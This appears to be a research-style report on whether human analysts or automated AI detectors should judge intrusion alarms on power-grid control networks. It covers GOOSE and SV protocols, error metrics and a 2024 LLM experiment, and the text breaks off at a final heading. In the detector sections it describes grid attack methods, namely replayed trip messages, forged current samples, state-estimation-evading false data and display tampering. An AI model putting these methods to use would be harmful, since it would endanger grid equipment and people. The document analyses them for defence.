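# Human Analysts and Automated AI Detectors in Power-Grid Cybersecurity: Errors, Speed, Adaptability and Scale

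## Grid control networks and the decisions made about an alarm

A grid control network consists of the computers, field devices and communication links that an electric utility uses to measure and operate its substations, power plants and lines. Engineers class it as operational technology (OT), which runs physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in an office. For a long time these networks had little contact with the outside world, but over the past two decades utilities have moved their long-distance links from dedicated serial lines to internet-compatible protocols. *Uncharted Networks* (Mai, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes this shift and presents measurements of a real bulk power grid. The attackers behind Ukraine's 2016 power outages exploited this shift by writing malware, Industroyer, that sent messages in one of the newer protocols, IEC 104, to map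 the devices it could reach.

Utilities watch their control networks for signs of intrusion. Software raises most of the alarms, since no person can read thousands of messages a second. A person or a program then has to judge whether each alarm is real and what to do about it. People who work on grid security disagree about which should decide, and the answer depends heavily on how the network works.

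### One measurement and one command

A control room uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to read and command remote equipment. The US standards institute NIST describes the usual layout in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A control center holds a server and the operators' screens, and radio, telephone, fiber or satellite links connect it to the field sites. Each site has a remote terminal unit (RTU) or a similar controller, an industrial computer that collects readings from the devices around it and passes commands to them.

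In a digital substation, a sensor on an outgoing line feeds a merging unit, which turns the line's current into a stream of numbers and broadcasts it on the substation's local network as Sampled Values (SV) messages. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory substation, built from industry hardware, that sends 4,800 of these messages a second. A protective relay, a small computer that looks for short circuits, reads the stream and works out the current, which is about 223 amperes in that laboratory under normal conditions. The remote terminal unit (RTU) picks up the relay's reading and sends it over the long-distance link. Some control servers request readings on a schedule, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, while others receive a report whenever a value changes. Software at the control center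 compares the reading with those from other substations, and the operator sees a number on a screen.

A command takes the same route in reverse. To open a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that cuts the current, an operator clicks on the screen. The control server sends the order to the RTU, which passes it to the relay, typically as a request-and-reply message called MMS. Speed matters from the relay onwards, so the relay broadcasts the trip signal as a GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event) message. The merging unit receives it and trips the breaker, and the breaker's new status travels back to the operator's screen. Often no operator is involved. When the SV stream shows a short circuit, the relay sends the GOOSE trip message by itself, because IEC 61850, the international standard for substation communication, allows only about 4 milliseconds for such a message to arrive.

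Many detectors rely on counters in GOOSE messages, which Moore (2026) explains in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*. When a state changes, the device sends a message immediately, then repeats it at growing intervals until the repeats reach a slow, steady rate. Every message has a state number, which goes up when the reported state changes, and a sequence number, which goes up with each repeat. A receiver can detect a lost message from a gap in the numbering.

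GOOSE's designers left out authentication and encryption because of the strict time limit, according to *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026). They also assumed, as Moore notes, that substation networks would stay isolated behind locked doors. Any device on the local network can therefore read, replay or invent a trip message. SV has the same gap, and *A Survey of Anomaly Detection Methods for Power Grids* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2023) points out that DNP3, which most North American utilities use, does too. Utilities can add a cryptographic code to each message, and *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) describes pairing that code with a rule-based detector as a fast defense suited to digital substations.

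### How these networks differ from an office

Traffic captured from working grids is regular in content but not in timing. This only partly supports researchers' usual assumption that an intruder should stand out because the same machines exchange short messages for years. *From Power to Water* (Ortiz, Rosso and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 8.2 hours of traffic, some 7 million packets, between one operator's control room and its remote sites. Three quarters of the packets were 100 bytes or smaller, and only 14 of the protocol's 127 defined data types appeared. Almost all the data messages carried measurements, and less than 1 percent were set-point commands, which tell a generator how much power to produce. Devices mostly reported when something changed, so the gaps between messages followed no fixed pattern.

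The network also changes over time. Mai and colleagues compared traffic captures taken a year apart at a system operator whose grid serves about 40 million people. Only 7 of 27 substations had stayed connected and still reported the same number of data points. (Both studies describe an operator of that size with four control servers, so they may well cover the same grid, in which case the public evidence on real bulk-grid traffic is thinner than two papers suggest.) *Anomaly Detection of SCADA Networks through Network Measurement Study*, a dissertation on one power grid and one gas pipeline, rejects the consensus that SCADA networks are stable and predictable. Ortiz and colleagues add that laboratory imitations of grid traffic tend towards simple, regular patterns, so a detector's laboratory score probably overstates how well it would perform on a real grid.

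OT equipment also stays in use longer than office equipment, lasting 10 to 15 years according to NIST, and over 20 for some systems, compared with three to five for office equipment. Many older devices lack encryption, error logs or even password protection. Engineers have to test every update and book outages days or weeks ahead. Old equipment also produces odd traffic that looks like an attack. Mai and colleagues found four RTUs that broke the IEC 104 standard in every packet they sent, though the operator's software could still read the packets. The likely cause was a setting for serial lines that was kept after an upgrade. Other RTUs repeatedly refused backup connections from the control servers, so most connections on the network lasted less than a second. The operator had not noticed, and it could not order a repair because other companies owned the devices.

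The consequences of a defender's mistake matter most. If a security program blocks an innocent message on an office network, someone has to send it again. On a substation network, the blocked message may be the trip command that would have cleared a real short circuit. Current then keeps flowing into the fault, endangering equipment and possibly people. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety. Its guide also offers support for both sides of the argument over who should decide. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but acknowledges that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of control, so automatic controllers may be necessary.

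### Four decisions, and who could take them

Handling an alarm involves at least four jobs, though talk of "human versus AI" treats them as one. Flagging picks out an event in the traffic as unusual. Triage is the first decision on the resulting alert, whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. Confirmation establishes that an attack is under way, rather than an equipment fault, a test or a badly configured device. Action changes something on the network or in the substation.

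Herath and colleagues ran a test that shows the difference between them clearly. They recorded a GOOSE trip message during a simulated fault and resent it once the line was healthy. The merging unit accepted the message, and the breaker opened while the current was normal. Suppose the same unexpected command arrived at a working substation.

| Decision | What needs settling | What a program could do | What a person could do |
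|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Is this trip message unusual? | Compare its state and sequence numbers with those of the last genuine message | Notice on the control-room screen that a breaker has opened for no visible reason |
| Triage | Does it deserve an investigation? | Close the alert if the maintenance calendar lists a relay test at that hour | Read the alert, look at recent ones from the same site, and make a call |
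| Confirmation | Is it an attack? | Match the trip against the measured current and the relay's event log | Phone the site, inspect the relay, and rule out a failed device |
| Action | What should change? | Drop further messages from the suspect source or shut its network port | Reclose the breaker, send a crew, or put the substation under manual control |

A utility can assign the four decisions to different parties, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. The laboratory's detector flagged the replayed trip by its mismatched counters and broadcast a warning, but it did not triage or confirm the alarm, and the breaker still opened. Much of the research on automatic detection also stops at flagging, so a high score there is evidence only about flagging. Confirmation is harder to automate than the table suggests, because much of the evidence lies outside the network, in a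 crew's schedule or the state of a relay cabinet.

Two phrases describe how people and programs can share the decision to act. With a human in the loop, the program proposes cutting off the suspect device but does so only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the program cuts it off automatically while a person watches and can stop or reverse the step. Protective relays already work much like this, since they trip the breaker and the operator finds out afterwards.

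Authors use the term "human in the loop" loosely. NIST's guide uses it where sensor readings go to a person for analysis because the sensors have no direct connection to the machinery. Zaboli, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Generative AI-Based Framework for Anomaly Detection in Multicast Messages*, use it for a detection process that takes account of cybersecurity guidelines recommended by people, which leaves open whether a person approves anything. When a paper reports that a model beat the "human in the loop", it is worth checking what the human did.

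### The main kinds of detector

The simplest detectors use written rules. Zaboli and colleagues list eight for GOOSE and eight for SV. Under the GOOSE rules, the sequence number must rise by exactly one with each repeat, and the state number must never fall. When the data changes, the state number must rise by one and the sequence number must return to zero. Addresses and identifiers must stay the same from one message to the next. More than ten messages within 10 microseconds, or more than 10 seconds of silence, also raises an alarm. An engineer can read such a rule and see why it raised an alarm. However, Herath and colleagues report that their rule-based detector, which caught the replayed trip, cannot catch a forged message that continues the counters and timing correctly. Signatures are rules that describe known attacks instead of correct behavior, so they cannot help until somebody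 has seen the attack.

Physical consistency checks test whether the content of messages is physically possible, regardless of their form. Control centers do this with state estimation software, which finds the grid state, essentially a set of voltages, that best fits many overlapping measurements. In simplified linear form, the measurements are z = Hx + e, where x is the true state, H describes how the grid turns that state into readings, and e is sensor noise. The estimate x̂ leaves a residual for each sensor, given by r = z − Hx̂. If the sum of the squared residuals, each scaled by the sensor's expected error, exceeds a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution, the software reports bad data. An attacker who knows H can evade this test by adding false values of the form Hc to the readings, which shifts the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c and leaves every residual unchanged.

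Zaboli and Hong (2025), in *Generative AI for Cybersecurity of Energy Management Systems*, count these stealth attacks among three ways to get past the check. The others are altering the database after the estimation has run and altering the operator's display so that an open breaker appears closed. Any argument for human judgment should account for the display attack, because the human judges from the display. The same limit applies inside a substation. When Herath and colleagues injected a forged SV stream with a peak of 20,000 amperes, the relay's calculated current rose from about 223 amperes to over 14,000 and its overcurrent protection operated. Checking that trip against the same stream would have shown no discrepancy, so exposing the forgery would have required a second, independent sensor.

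Supervised models are trained on examples that someone has labeled as normal or as attack. Others learn from normal traffic alone. The usual example is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the features of each message through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. Moore's has a middle layer of 32 units. After training on normal messages, an autoencoder reconstructs those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the engineer sets a limit on the reconstruction error and treats anything above it as an alarm. Recurrent versions process a sequence of messages, so they can also detect abnormal order or timing.

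In *AI-driven Anomaly Detection with ICS Protocols in Smart Grids*, Muhammad, Singh and German use a simpler statistical method called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after few splits. They argue that signatures and fixed thresholds struggle against evolving attacks. However, their test on simulated MMS traffic covered only one attack type, a flood of more than 5,000 requests within seconds, so it is weak evidence for a claim about attacks that change. Trained models are also vulnerable to drift, a change in normal traffic over time that makes the detector less accurate. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, list drift among the risks in their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*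 (2025).

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are the newest candidates. Zaboli and colleagues gave one their written rules and logs of GOOSE and SV packets, and had it look for violations. Zaboli and Hong gave models marked-up images of an operator's display from a small standard test grid. LLMs are attractive because an engineer can describe a new threat in ordinary language instead of retraining a model. CISA's guidance places them mostly away from the equipment. In the industry's layered scheme, which runs from sensors at level 0 to the corporate network at levels 4 and 5, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at the top, possibly on data exported from the control network. The guidance also notes that developers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input does not always produce the same response. This is a problem for flagging,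 but less of one for triage if somebody reads the output. AI agents, which can start actions by themselves and often have an LLM at their center, could let the same randomness affect equipment such as breakers more directly.

### Counting the errors

Any comparison between these detectors, or between a detector and a person, needs a count of errors, and the choice of measure can make a poor detector look good. Moore tested an autoencoder on simulated substation traffic in which 93.2 percent of the messages were normal. Scaled to 10,000 messages, the published results work out like this:

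| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 572 | 107 | 679 |
| Harmless | 713 | 8,608 | 9,321 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, here 713 of 9,321, or 7.6 percent. The miss rate is the share of attacks it does not flag, 107 of 679, or 15.8 percent. Many papers instead give recall, which is 100 percent minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 572 of 1,285, or 44.5 percent. Accuracy is the share of all events that the detector classifies correctly, 572 plus 8,608 out of 10,000, or 91.8 percent. Papers often also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.58 here on a scale from 0 to 1.

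Accuracy is misleading here because it depends on the base rate, the share of all examined events that are attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would score 93.2 percent on this traffic, higher than the autoencoder, but would miss every attack. Precision also depends on the base rate, and it falls as attacks become rarer even if the false alarm rate and miss rate stay the same. With the autoencoder's false alarm rate of 7.6 percent, an analyst working through its alerts would find more false ones than true ones.

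The same table can record a person's decisions. In alert triage, an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack adds to the misses, and one who sends a harmless alert on for investigation adds to the false alarms. Published tests rarely count people's errors on the same events as the machine's, which makes it hard to check many claims about who makes fewer errors.

The meaning of a false positive is also ambiguous in control networks, according to *Anomaly Detection of SCADA Networks through Network Measurement Study*. Mai and colleagues' captures contain a good example. One backup link sent its keep-alive message every 430 seconds, probably because someone had set a timer wrongly, while the other backup links averaged 30 seconds. An alert on that link would count as a false alarm in the table above because no attacker was involved, but an engineer who may one day need the link would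 probably want the alert.

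## Three views on who should decide

People mostly agree that software should flag unusual events on a control network, but they disagree about who should handle the resulting alarms. One camp wants a person to confirm the attack and approve any action that affects the equipment. Another wants the detector to act on its own, since people are slow and scarce. A third would divide the work according to how much damage a mistake could do, how much time there is, and how certain the detection can be. These views overlap, and one piece of official guidance contains both the fullest case for the first and much of the material for the third.

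### A person should decide

That guidance appeared on December 3, 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it in partnership with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principle on oversight begins, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety here means physical safety, such as keeping machinery from injuring people or damaging property. People have always built tools to enforce it, and the agencies treat AI as one more tool. A protective relay trips a breaker by itself, but an engineer chose its settings and is responsible for them. On this view, someone must be responsible for a detector's decisions in the same way.

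The agencies' case rests largely on reliability. They warn that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that an LLM can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer. An operator who acts on a false answer could damage equipment or halt production. The agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also worry about tight coupling, in which one automated action sets off the next and a single error grows into a cascading failure.

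Speed makes this worse because it leaves operators less time to step in. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They therefore advise caution with AI that directly influences control, and tell owners to limit such control unless a human is in the loop.

People can also draw on evidence that the program may lack. The agencies suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against voltage readings, vibration and temperature sensors, or their own senses. In the laboratory attack described earlier, Herath and colleagues fed a relay forged current samples, and only such an independent source would have exposed the forgery. A program could read a second sensor too, so this is an argument for independent evidence. It favors a person only where the evidence is hard to feed into a program, such as what a maintenance crew reports by phone.

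The argument that people should stay involved to keep their skills is harder to answer. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they list maintaining those skills among the benefits of keeping people in the decision. This argument would hold even if the detector were always more accurate than the staff in normal operation, because they would still need those skills when the detector is down or an attacker controls it.

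LLMs and deep learning models often work opaquely, which makes their decisions hard to explain or audit afterwards. The agencies say it is unclear whether current explanation tools would be good enough for OT. AI systems may also fail the safety certifications that industrial equipment has to pass.

The sentence about LLMs covers only physical safety, because the agencies use "safety" in that sense and define "security" separately. It does not forbid an LLM from closing an alert about a strange login on an office server, which is a security decision. Cutting off a relay's messages is both a security and a safety decision, since it could block a genuine trip. In a substation, the sentence therefore covers most actions but little of triage. The advice is also voluntary, and the word "limit" allows exceptions.

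CISA and its partners argue for human decisions, but they also accept AI in detection and expect utilities to buy detectors. They note that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models that look for anomalies locally. For the corporate network, they list AI that combines OT and IT data to find anomalies and threats. Their examples for that level include "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems", though they don't specify how much autonomy they would accept. BP contributed to the document, as did several security companies, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell AI-based detection.

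The agencies' advice is weak on timing. They recommend a human in the loop partly because of "latency limitations", meaning that an AI system may be too slow for the strict timing of a control process, but adding a person makes the process slower still. The advice makes sense if the aim is to keep AI out of the fast part of control and leave that to relays and other conventional automation. It does little to help a utility during an attack that moves faster than anyone can approve a response.

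In their list of risks, the agencies also warn that false alarms from an AI system distract operators and can lead to further human error, and that operators who depend on the system may miss whatever it misses. Both problems make it harder for operators to check the system as they are supposed to.

### The detector should decide

Supporters of automatic decisions reply that utilities have few analysts who understand both network security and substations, that these analysts cannot work around the clock, and that two of them may judge the same alert differently. If a utility receives 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst spends one minute on each, reading them takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and any alerts the staff do not reach get no decision.

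In 2024, Zaboli and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, made the most systematic case for this view as it applies to substations. They want a system that copes "without the involvement of a human expert at each step". Experts would still write the recommendations that the LLM follows, and the system is meant to imitate the pattern of their past decisions. People would therefore exercise their judgment earlier, when they can do so once and carefully. This proposal is more attractive than simply removing people, and critics should address this version of the view.

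Their paper compares three approaches on twelve criteria: a process with a human in the loop, conventional machine learning, and their own system, in which an LLM analyzes substation messages in a guided dialogue. In shortened form, these are their claims:

| Criterion | Human in the loop | Conventional machine learning | LLM dialogue system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Depends on operators' availability and expertise | Fixed input and output formats | Ordinary language, complex questions |
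| Response time | Depends on the operator, with possible delays | Generally fast, slower with complex models or large datasets | Near real time |
| Adaptability | Follows human expertise, but people may need retraining | Limited without retraining | High, through new prompts or further training |
| Decision process | Expert judgment, possibly subjective or inconsistent | Black box | Transparent, with reasons |
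| Error rate | Human error and bias, varying with expertise | Depends on the model and its training data | Low |
| User experience | Possible communication problems | Often demands technical expertise | Easy, little expertise needed |
| Learning | Slower, through sharing knowledge | Needs retraining on new data | Continual and rapid |
| Customization | Depends on the operator | Possible, with significant effort | High |
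| Data handling | Complex data may exceed human ability | Needs structured input | Copes with unstructured text |
| Scalability | Limited | Depends on computing resources | High |
| New attacks | Depends on people recognizing them | May miss attacks unlike its training data | Adapts quickly |
| Complex cases | Depends on experience, may need escalation | May struggle with edge cases | Copes through reasoning |

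The LLM column lists no drawbacks. Elsewhere in the paper, Zaboli and colleagues concede that users need time to trust their system, that its response time can vary with complexity, and that it may struggle with very complex cases or situations outside its training data. This last limitation is hard to reconcile with the final two rows.

The sourcing is thin as well. The sources for the table as a whole are two papers on LLM dialogue systems, one on personal AI assistants, and two reviews of machine learning for anomaly detection. None of the five titles concerns human analysts, so the column on people looks more like common sense than measurement. It may be right, but "subject to human errors and biases" is true of every person in every job, so a utility can't use it to judge whether its analysts err more often than a detector would.

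Some rows can be challenged without running a test. The credit for handling unstructured text matters little for GOOSE and SV, whose messages have fixed fields. The team extracted ten fields from each GOOSE message and seven from each SV message. "Near real time" is given without a number, but a detector that takes four seconds can't do some of the substation jobs that one taking four milliseconds can. The claim of transparency contradicts CISA and its partners, who list LLMs among the systems that often work opaquely. Both could be partly right, because an LLM can always give a reason for its verdict, but that reason may have little to do with how the model reached it.

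Inconsistency is the strongest complaint against human analysts, but it favors simple software over LLMs. A written rule about sequence numbers classifies the same message the same way every time, while an LLM with the usual built-in randomness may not. The paper's experiment, covered in the next section, also leaves the claims about human analysts mostly untested, because its "human-in-the-loop" process ran on LLMs too.

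The other half of the case concerns attackers. Cui and Wang's newspaper report *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变* ("From Passive Defense to Active Coordination and Intelligent Defense," 2026) covers a forum held on September 14, 2026, during China's national cybersecurity week. Zhu Wenlei, chief executive of the Chinese security company Chaitin, argued there that finding a valuable software flaw used to take a few top experts a long time, but that attacks have been becoming industrialized since 2025. Zhu said attackers may soon combine reconnaissance and flaw-finding in one automated process, with large numbers of AI agents working around the clock. Zhu expects this to put growing strain on defenses that rely on human analysis and response. At the same event, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, called for a national defense system with AI at its core.

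At that forum Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, said that attack and defense now play out within hours, while organizations across all industries take about 43 days on average to fix a high-risk flaw. The gap is probably wider in OT, where engineers book outages weeks ahead. A detector that confirms attacks in a second does not speed up repairs, although it could limit the damage in the meantime. None of these speakers was talking about grid control networks in particular, and Chaitin and Huawei both sell security products.

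Chinese grid companies have gone further than most in putting the idea into practice. China Southern Power Grid runs provincial and city monitoring centers using a protection product it developed itself. Xiong (2026), in *好评中国*, a Chinese newspaper commentary, puts the product's alert accuracy at 96.8 percent and its detection rate for software flaws at over 92 percent. Xiong argues that AI has to be met with AI, borrowing an image from a 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping warned against fighting aircraft and artillery with broadswords and spears. Xiong doesn't define "alert accuracy." If it means precision, only about one alert in 31 is false, which would be superb. If it means the share of all events that the product classifies correctly, even a poor detector could reach 96.8 percent, for the reasons that Moore's autoencoder illustrated. Xiong also doesn't say who acts on the alerts.

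State Grid, the country's other big grid company, has the better-known example, a 2026 pilot of an AI security system at its information and telecommunications center. *State Grid Tech Arm Deploys AI-Driven Cyber Defense System* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), an English-language article, draws on the center's announcement and on technicians' comments in Chinese media. The article reports that the system took 10 minutes to do vulnerability scanning that had taken a senior security engineer a week. The system built a mock target network, searched it for eight common types of web flaw, and produced a report on nearly 50 flaws that the testers had defined in advance. No attack was in progress and no alarm needed judging, so the result is evidence about preparing for attacks and has almost no bearing on who should decide during one.

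According to ChinaTechNews, the system in the same pilot also sorts tens of thousands of security alerts a day, picks out the real threats and reconstructs the chain of events behind them, which cut the average investigation from about an hour to 10 minutes. This work is triage, and perhaps some confirmation. The system also writes firewall rules from traffic patterns and takes action by deploying them automatically, removing permissions that are redundant or too broad. This reduced manual firewall work by 90 percent. On a control network, however, such a rule could remove a seldom-used permission that a backup link needs in an emergency.

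ChinaTechNews reports neither false alarms nor misses alongside these figures, and a 10-minute investigation is no improvement on an hour-long one if it reaches the wrong answer. It is also unclear whether anyone approves a firewall rule before it takes effect. The center says it wants a system that responds to threats within seconds, around the clock, which would leave little time for approval. State Grid still uses human teams, however. *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* (Talbert, 2026) describes standing cyber teams at both Chinese companies, which call them "red and blue team special forces" (red teams attack in exercises, blue teams defend).

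American officials are also enthusiastic about AI for grid security, but few of their public statements express this view. *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that in November 2026 department officials described AI that helps find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. The White House has its own AI initiative, Gold Eagle, which S&P Global (2026) reported in July as an effort to head off cyber risks to critical infrastructure. A utility could use AI to find flaws and still require a person to approve every response to an alarm.

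### The answer should depend on the decision

Unlike the other two, the third camp thinks that who should decide depends on the action. Closing a duplicate alert and disconnecting a relay differ so much that a rule covering both will be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

Explicit supporters of this view are harder to find than the separate ideas that make it up. The closest thing to an official statement is again the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, in which human involvement grows with the possible consequences. It distinguishes passive AI systems, which only make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. Engineers can feed a passive system's recommendations into the procedure they already use to approve changes. For AI that is actively rewriting control logic, CISA and its partners want built-in points at which a person must intervene.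 A safety limit, a conflicting reading from another sensor or a change in the system's state could each trigger one.

The agencies also divide decisions between people and machines by certainty. They tell operators to set performance thresholds below which a plant falls back from AI to conventional automation or manual control. They want operators to know when a system tends to fail and how its false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. Dividing decisions by urgency has a longer history. NIST already accepts, in its guide, automatic controllers where people cannot keep up, and protective relays work on that principle.

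Simple decision theory shows how consequence, urgency and certainty fit together. Let p be the probability that an alarm is a real attack. Let L be the harm the attacker does while everyone waits for a person, and C the harm done by acting on a harmless event before a person can undo it. Acting at once is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If a wrong action would do nine times as much harm as waiting, the detector should act alone only when it is more than 90 percent certain. If the harms are reversed, anything above 10 percent is enough. Alerts from Moore's autoencoder were real 44.5 percent of the time on simulated traffic, so it would qualify to act alone only in the second case. The formula assumes that the person, once involved, gets the answer right, and that someone can put numbers on C and L, which is difficult for a substation.

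The approach works best when the three considerations agree. CISA and its partners describe a hypothetical case like this, in which an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Nothing is urgent, the worst outcome they list is that the company replaces a part too early, and staff have weeks to check the prediction, so a person can decide without rushing. At the other end, a program that drops an exact duplicate of an alert already under investigation risks very little.

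The conflict between urgency, stakes and uncertainty is worst in cases like the forged current samples. If the current is real, the breaker has to open within a fraction of a second, but if an attacker invented it, opening the breaker is what the attacker wants. Urgency is a reason to let the machine decide, while the stakes and uncertainty are reasons to leave the decision to a person, who could not possibly act in time. Utilities have in effect already chosen to let the breaker trip.

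Members of the first camp can object that the line between passive and active tasks is less clear than it looks. A detector that closes alerts touches no equipment, but if it closes the alert about a real intrusion, no person learns that there was a decision to make. Triage can therefore have the same consequences as action, though later and less visibly. A utility that divides the work would need to check a sample of the closed alerts, which would take up some of the labor it hoped to save.

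Opponents object that attackers can also study how decisions are divided between people and software. If certain events always trigger an automatic cut-off, an intruder might forge them to make the defense disconnect a healthy device. An intruder can also exploit events that always wait for a person by striking when few people are on duty. This is a reason to keep the rules confidential and test them rigorously, and it applies even more strongly to a utility that automates everything.

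Dividing the work also takes more knowledge than either of the simpler rules, because somebody has to measure how a given detector performs on a given kind of decision. The US government has begun to build facilities for such measurements. One is the Mjölnir testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which evaluates AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). A utility could hardly follow the third view without a testbed, though having one doesn't commit the department to that view.

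### Where evidence could settle the matter

Part of the dispute is not about facts. The agencies' claim that humans are responsible for functional safety would stand even if detectors never made a mistake, because it concerns who must answer for the outcome. Most of the rest turns on things that somebody could measure:

1. **Errors on the same events.** Given identical substation messages and identical background information, do trained analysts or automated detectors produce fewer false alarms, and which of them miss fewer attacks? The two counts have to stay separate, since one side could win on each. Zaboli and colleagues' claim about human error depends on the answer.

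2. **The value of an alert when attacks are rare.** At the rate of attacks that a working utility actually faces, what share of a detector's alerts are real? A detector that acts on its own alerts needs a much higher share than one that only asks for attention.

3. **Time.** How long does an attack take from the first malicious message to physical harm, and how long do a person and a program each need to reach a decision? Against this belongs the cost of a wrong automatic action, for example the minutes that a line spends without protection.

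4. **Unfamiliar attacks.** When an attack resembles nothing in the training data or the rulebook, how often does each side notice it? The test has to withhold the attack from the people as well as from the model.

5. **Change over the years.** As a network gains devices and its traffic shifts, how fast does a detector's accuracy decline, and how much work restores it? The same question applies to analysts, who gain experience but also leave for other jobs.

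6. **Coverage.** What fraction of a utility's traffic and alerts can its staff examine properly, and does their accuracy fall as the queue grows? If people can handle everything that matters after some simple filtering, the argument from scarcity loses most of its force.

7. **Supervision.** When a person reviews a detector's decisions, what share of its mistakes does the person catch, and how many correct decisions does the person wrongly overturn? The first view needs the catch rate to be high. The third needs it to be high at least for the decisions that it reserves for people.

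## The direct comparison on substation messages

The claim that an automated system makes fewer errors on substation messages than a process involving people rests on one experiment, published by Zaboli and colleagues in 2024. They recorded GOOSE and SV traffic on a laboratory testbed of relays, a merging unit and network switches, with a simulator in place of the power grid. LLMs had to distinguish normal messages from anomalies, which included injected data, replayed messages, floods of traffic, and faults such as a device that stopped sending messages. The team compared two ways of getting the LLMs to do this.

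In the "human-in-the-loop" condition, the team gave an LLM the messages and a list of written checks, which they call human recommendations. The automated condition used a task-oriented dialogue, a structured type of conversation better known from booking assistants. At each turn, the system reads the whole conversation so far and extracts the values it needs, such as a message's addresses and counters. It then runs a database query built from the checks, chooses an action and writes a reply. The team gave this system images of the data to save effort.

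Both conditions ran at three levels of "training", with zero, five or eight checks. Training here means only that the team supplied more checks, without adjusting the model.

### The eight checks

The 2024 study gives the checks mostly as pseudocode. Zaboli, Choi and Hong (2024), in *Leveraging Conversational Generative AI for Anomaly Detection in Digital Substations*, put all sixteen into words, which this table shortens:

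| | GOOSE | SV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sequence number rises by one with each message | The sample count stays between 0 and 4,799 |
| 2 | When the data changes, the state number rises by one and the sequence number returns to 0 | The sample count climbs to 4,799, then returns to 0 |
| 3 | The state number never falls | The sample count never falls before reaching 4,799 |
| 4 | Addresses and identifiers stay the same | Addresses and identifiers stay the same |
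| 5 | The time has the right format | The time has the right format |
| 6 | No more than 10 messages arrive within 10 microseconds | Messages arrive 200 to 215 microseconds apart |
| 7 | No silence lasts longer than 10 seconds | No more than 12 messages arrive within 2.083 milliseconds |
| 8 | When the data changes, the state number stays the same and the sequence number rises | The sample count rises by one with each message |

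The five-check level used checks 1 to 5, so an LLM at that level had no rule about floods or silences.

Suppose a relay repeats a GOOSE message with state number 27 and sequence numbers 150, 151 and 152. If the next sequence number is 155, check 1 raises an alarm, because two messages have gone missing or somebody has inserted a false one. Suppose instead that the breaker opens after message 152. The relay correctly sends state number 28 and sequence number 0, which satisfies check 2. But check 1 requires sequence number 153, and check 8 requires the state number to stay at 27. Checks 2 and 8 contradict each other, and the 2024 pseudocode contains the same conflict. A program that applied the printed list literally would raise an alarm every time a breaker operated.

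A 60-hertz grid with 80 samples per cycle produces 4,800 samples a second, so messages should arrive about 208 microseconds apart. The sample count numbers each second's samples from 0 to 4,799, then returns to 0. A jump from 2,114 to 2,116 means that a sample is missing, while a fall from 2,114 to 1,900 suggests a replay. SV check 8 also contains a slip. It makes no exception for the return to 0, so a literal implementation would raise a false alarm once a second.

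An engineer could correct these slips in minutes. An LLM already trained on how GOOSE works might work correctly despite them. That would be an advantage over careless code, but the experiment did not test for it.

### The results

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the scores are history and no guide to what an LLM can do now. Accuracy, in percent, depended on the number of checks as follows:

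| Condition and model | SV, 0 checks | SV, 5 | SV, 8 | GOOSE, 0 checks | GOOSE, 5 | GOOSE, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led, ChatGPT 4.0 | 65 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 80 | 97.5 |
| Human-led, Claude | 50 | 72.5 | 91.25 | 67.5 | 75 | 82.5 |
| Human-led, Google Bard | 50 | 62.5 | 80 | 65 | 75 | 86.25 |
| Automated, Claude | 91.25 | 95 | 97.5 | 91.25 | 95 | 97.5 |

Zaboli and colleagues emphasize the comparison between the automated and human-led processes when both use Claude. With all eight checks, the automated system reached 97.5 percent on both message types, against 91.25 percent (SV) and 82.5 percent (GOOSE) for the human-led process. They take this as support for their wider case for automation. ChatGPT 4.0 matched the automated system's accuracy in the human-led process, however, and they acknowledge that it came very close to that system.

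The team also tried the automated system on other models. It failed outright on two of the four, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini Advanced (the successor to Bard), because they kept failing on the images. Neither has an automated score, so there is no automated result to compare with the best human-led model. Microsoft Copilot did finish, but its published figures cannot be right. For SV with all checks, it reportedly caught 97 percent of the anomalies and passed 97 percent of the harmless messages, so its accuracy should also be 97 percent, but the published figure is 94 percent.

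### Reconstructing the counts

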